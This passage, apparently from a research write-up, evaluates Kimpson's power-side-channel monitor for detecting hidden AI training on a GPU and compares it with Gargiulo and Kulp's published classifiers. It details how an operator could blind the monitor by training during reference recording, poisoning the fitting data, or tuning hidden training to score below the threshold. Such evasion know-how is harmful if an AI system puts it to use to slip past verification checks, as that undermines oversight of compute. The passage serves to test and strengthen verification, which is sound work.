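A monitor that sounds an alarm whenever the GPU is idle is useless, but the verifier will notice the problem. The monitor in the last row is more dangerous because, from the outside, it looked as quiet as the working one. Its model's training data included no idle GPUs, so it gave idle windows very high scores. Those windows helped set the threshold, which rose above the scores of hidden training as well, so the monitor missed it.

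An operator could deliberately cause the same failure by training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 windows, about 28 minutes of recording. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, was enough to hide the run that was hardest to detect. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of windows exceed. The training windows made up 5 percent of the new total of 358, so the threshold rose to the level of their scores.

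Contaminating the other part of the reference, the windows used to fit the model, takes only a little longer. When training made up 7 percent of those windows, the monitor stopped flagging an ordinary training run that updated all of a model's weights, but it still flagged LoRA fine-tuning. It missed the hardest hidden run completely only when training made up 60 percent.

A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking for an alarm. This test would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because it flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training windows. The monitor blinded by 90 seconds of training would have passed, though, because it still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles declared work as closely as an operator's hidden training might.

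The reference has to come from the operator's own chips, so inspectors would need a way to make sure nothing else runs during the recording. Nuclear warhead inspectors who compare weapons with a template have the same problem, since they must first establish that the template is a real warhead.

### Published classifiers on new recordings

Kimpson also tested how classifiers that had learned from examples of training jobs handle his recordings. He refitted the two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* on their published data. One version learned only from ordinary work, and the other also learned from their four disguises. The table shows the percentage of windows that each version flagged as training.

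| Work in Kimpson's recordings | Fitted on ordinary work | Fitted on disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 | 100 |
| Text generation | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt processing | 2.4 | 100 |
| Training beside inference, 25% or 75% training | 100 | 100 |
| Training beside inference, 50% training | 0 | 100 |

The version fitted on ordinary work completely missed one of the three hidden runs. The version that had learned from disguises caught it but flagged all prompt processing as training. A third forest, which Kimpson fitted to 300 new recordings of the same design from his own GPU, detected only 0.6 percent of that hidden run and flagged every window of prompt processing.

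The errors on prompt processing are surprising, because it was the only kind of inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's data. Neither version made any errors on text generation, which the data did not include. The disguises that mix training with inference may have led the forest to associate prompt processing with training. Model size could also be responsible, since Kimpson's network had 168 million weights and Gargiulo and Kulp's models had between 4 and 21 billion.

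These results also show how an average can hide an error in a single workload. The version fitted on disguises had a false-positive rate of 16.7 percent over all declared inference, below Kimpson's limit of 20 percent for a usable transfer. The average was that low because the recordings contained five times as much text generation as prompt processing. An operator who mostly processed long prompts would have set off false alarms almost constantly.

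The comparison isn't a fair test of the original classifiers. Kimpson's equipment sampled the current about 50 times more slowly and had no filter against aliasing, which may account for some of the errors. His refitted version also reached 91 percent accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with their 97 percent.

His declared-work check also had an advantage, because he fitted it on the GPU it later monitored. A classifier that he fitted on the same GPU, with examples of training and of disguises other than the one under test, also caught all 188 episodes and every window of training beside inference. It raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation, while the declared-work check raised none.

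### One small model on one GPU

Kimpson's declared work came from a single small network in three states. A cloud company serves many models to customers whose requests change by the hour, and the reference would have to include each kind of load. Kimpson didn't test how fast the reference would grow. Hidden training would probably also be more likely to resemble some part of a wider range of declared work, and the scores already overlapped slightly even when the declared work came from one small network.

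Kimpson recorded only one GPU, while a large training run would use many. His probe also did not measure the current that the card draws through its slot on the server board. He tested detection of most disguises on recordings he had used to develop the method, so only the test-day alarms and the false-positive rates come from data he had not used for development.

None of the disguises was adjusted in response to the detector. An operator with a copy of the model could adjust the timing of hidden training until its score fell below the threshold. The adjustment might not have to be large, because the lowest-scoring window in the hardest hidden run scored 0.658 and the threshold was 0.629. The set also left out LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest disguise in both Gargiulo and Kulp's study and Rahman and Tajdari's.
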